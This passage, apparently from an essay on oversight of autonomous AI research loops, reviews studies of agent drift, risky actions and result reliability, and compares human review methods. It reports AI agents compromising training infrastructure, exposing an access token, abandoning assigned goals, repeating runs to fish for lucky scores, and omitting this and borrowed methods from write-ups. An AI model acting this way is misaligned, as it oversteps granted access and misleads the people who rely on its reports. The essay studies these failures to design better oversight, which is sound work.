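What the agents chose to do depended heavily on the model. All three runs of GPT-5 and all three of o3 produced projects, while in all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 the agent examined its own nature. One o3 agent first planned to build a knowledge base, then chose ant colonies as its topic and devised an algorithm based on repellent scent trails. It then connected the algorithm to safety in reinforcement learning and wrote a simulation that it could not run.

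A research loop does have a task, so these results don't predict how often it will drift. They do suggest that a model falls back on its habits wherever its instructions leave a choice open, and "Keep the lithium analysis up to date" leaves far more open than "has Harrow reopened?" *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) offers similar evidence. Its agents chose their own questions and carried them through to finished papers, and the one or two sentences that set the research area changed the kind of research they produced. AI reviewers rated the papers' novelty as low.

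A precise question doesn't prevent drift either. One task in Kirgis and colleagues' study was to design a detector that warns when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data it was built for. Opus tried and rejected six approaches within fourteen hours. With more than 100 hours left, it decided instead to write a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions, which required a paper and gave the agent no way to report failure, may have contributed to this change.

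On the other question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its method after five. Both agents also ignored paper length limits they had acknowledged earlier. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this partly to compaction. But restating the instructions probably isn't enough, since the harness in the run with Sol supplied them again at every turn and many of the same failures still appeared.

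It may help to require every new brief to name the conclusion that its answer could change, which would be hard to do for a brief about the patent lawsuit. A fresh session given only the client's question and the new brief could then judge whether the connection is real, without the chain of findings that made the lawsuit seem relevant. The harness could also compare the wording of each new question with the original, but a question about the plant's permit matters even though its wording is nothing like "how much lithium will there be next year?"

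### From reading to acting

Drift can also change the actions a loop takes. Early questions usually need only reading, but later ones may be easier to answer if the model subscribes to a database, runs a program or contacts someone. All of these can count as research, so an instruction to "research Harrow's output" doesn't specify where the loop should stop.

The research agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study rented computing equipment, repaired it when it failed, and sent drafts to outside review services, all with permission. But one of them also saved an access token, which works like a password, in the project's code repository. Anyone who obtained the repository could then have used the token until someone cancelled it. The agent apparently didn't intend to expose anything, so a rule against harmful actions would probably not have stopped it, but software that scans files for passwords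 before saving them could have.

In the most serious case, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its isolated training environments on July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents "had compromised our research infrastructure." It later restored the service with much stricter limits. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened the environments and extended its monitoring. The case shows that a company with direct control over its agents may discover a breach only after it has happened, and that the repair can disrupt training even when the company can undo the damage. The report gives few details about what the agents did, but the shutdown suggests that they were in training and not working as research assistants, so the case doesn't show how often a worker would go beyond its assigned task.

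The third premise therefore needs a stricter test once a loop can act. Before giving the lithium model's workers a new tool, the developer should ask what the worst use of it would be and whether anyone could reverse that. For example, a worker with a read-only account at a commodities database can waste money on downloads, but one with the client's trading account could buy lithium.

### How far to trust the results

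Recent models working alone on hard research problems have produced weak results and described them in flattering terms. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an October test by the research group Epoch AI, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a method for training models. The target was to match the improvement from a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of that improvement after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable achieved no real improvement.

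Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the method's true level. Both models wrote in their reasoning that the repeats would falsely raise their scores. Fable wrote that they were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. In their write-ups, both models also played down how much they had borrowed from earlier methods.

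In an unattended loop, a running model that accepted the write-up would save the inflated score as a finding, and later workers would build on a method that doesn't work. Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves.

In a study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all the engineering and ran hundreds of experiments, but the people who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to the choice of data, the weak experiments and conclusions that went beyond the evidence. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the main agents had hidden or misrepresented results. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught all five.

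The two studies may differ on honesty because Epoch's agents were trying to raise a score, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents were writing for critical reviewers. This is only a guess, since the studies also tested different Claude models. Both studies are small. Epoch tested one problem, and Kirgis and colleagues tested two questions, with reviewers who knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some core members of their team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. Epoch tried two of the stronger models released since, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. They did better but still fell short of the published method, which both had probably learned in training. Astra based its own method on the published one without mentioning it.

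Agents are improving quickly at ordinary research tasks. The table shows OpenAI's estimates, reported by The Rundown AI, of how often its agents completed its researchers' tasks without human intervention.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Some of the increase may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, because the mix of tasks changed over the period. Success also depends on the task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimated rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Even at the better October rate, a loop that needed three successful tasks in a row would finish without help only about 10% of the time, assuming the outcomes were independent.

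Epoch found similar results when it tested models on its own office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on tasks such as planning research projects and graphic design. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later tested six models, including the two newest, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

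A low success rate is less of a problem if readers can tell which results are good. To find out whether they can, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined the published record of 24 working research systems in *Autonomous Research Agents*. They found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or activity logs needed to reproduce a run, and only 38% described any method for checking whether a result was new. Nine of the systems fully closed the loop, choosing their next step from their own results. Only one of those nine had an externally validated check inside the loop, and that system predates language model agents.

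Missing records don't make a result wrong. The survey's sample is also small, and its two raters agreed less often about novelty checks and autonomy than about whether a system had released its files. But the pattern fits the other evidence. Autonomous research is most trustworthy where something other than a model's opinion can reject a bad result. For example, Lean checks Colombo's proofs, so a reader doesn't have to trust the agent that wrote them.

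Ordinary publication can also expose errors, though more slowly. On October 6, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. According to The Rundown AI, the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It revised another fourteen the same day. A supply forecast has no proof checker and few outside readers, and next year's actual supply figures will come too late to help the client. The lithium loop therefore deserves less trust than Colombo, even if it uses a better model.

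### Reviewing part of the work

The usual argument against reviewing every step is that there is too much for people to review. OpenAI's researchers averaged 5.7 agent-workdays per person per day in October. Counting eight hours as a workday, each person's agents did about 46 hours of work a day. Even if checking took only a tenth as long as the work, it would fill more than half of the person's day. At five minutes per report, a person would need seven hours to review the lithium model's 84 workers.

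The reply is right that a person can't review every step, but they can review some. The table compares three ways to do this for the 84 workers.

| Form of review | Person's time | Good at catching | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance | A few minutes | A badly chosen question or a forbidden action | Drift and wrong findings |
| Random sample of ten reports | 50 minutes | A high overall error rate | A single serious error |
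| Review at set points | 20 minutes after the first level, then the final draft | Drift and unnecessary research | An error that looks plausible in the report |

Colombo uses approval in advance. It can search for unsolved problems and rank them by importance and difficulty, but a person chooses which one to pursue. This takes the person little time and leaves them the decision that a model seems least able to make well. For the lithium model, the client could approve the question, the budget and a list of permitted actions. This approval would not show whether the eventual findings were true.

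Sampling measures how well the loop works overall. If 4 of the 84 reports are wrong, a random sample of ten has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them. But if only one error matters, such as a false tonnage for Harrow, the sample has a 12% chance of including it. The person would do better to read the few reports that affect the forecast most and take a small random sample of the rest. The random sample is still necessary because the running model may be wrong about which reports matter.

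Review at set points works best early, while the tree of questions is narrow. After the first level, a person can read the four reports in 20 minutes. If one of them leads to the patent lawsuit, dropping that branch avoids running 20 workers. A similar review after fourteen hours might have corrected the agent that gave up on its detector, since the change of goal was easy to see and more than 100 hours remained. Another review belongs before any irreversible step, such as sending the forecast.

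Models can review the work between these points. Colombo's workers report at regular checkpoints to a coordinating agent, which can let them continue, pause them or give them limited guidance. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the AI reviewers noticed many of the faults the human experts later raised, but listed the serious ones among many minor ones. The main agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When one outside review service was more lenient than the others, both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

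An AI reviewer could therefore be more useful for choosing what a person reads than for approving the work. It could send the client any report that two reviewers disagree about, with the one objection that would change the forecast. It is uncertain how well this would work. Both papers in the study were bad, so the fact that the reviewers consistently rejected them doesn't show that they could recognise a good one.
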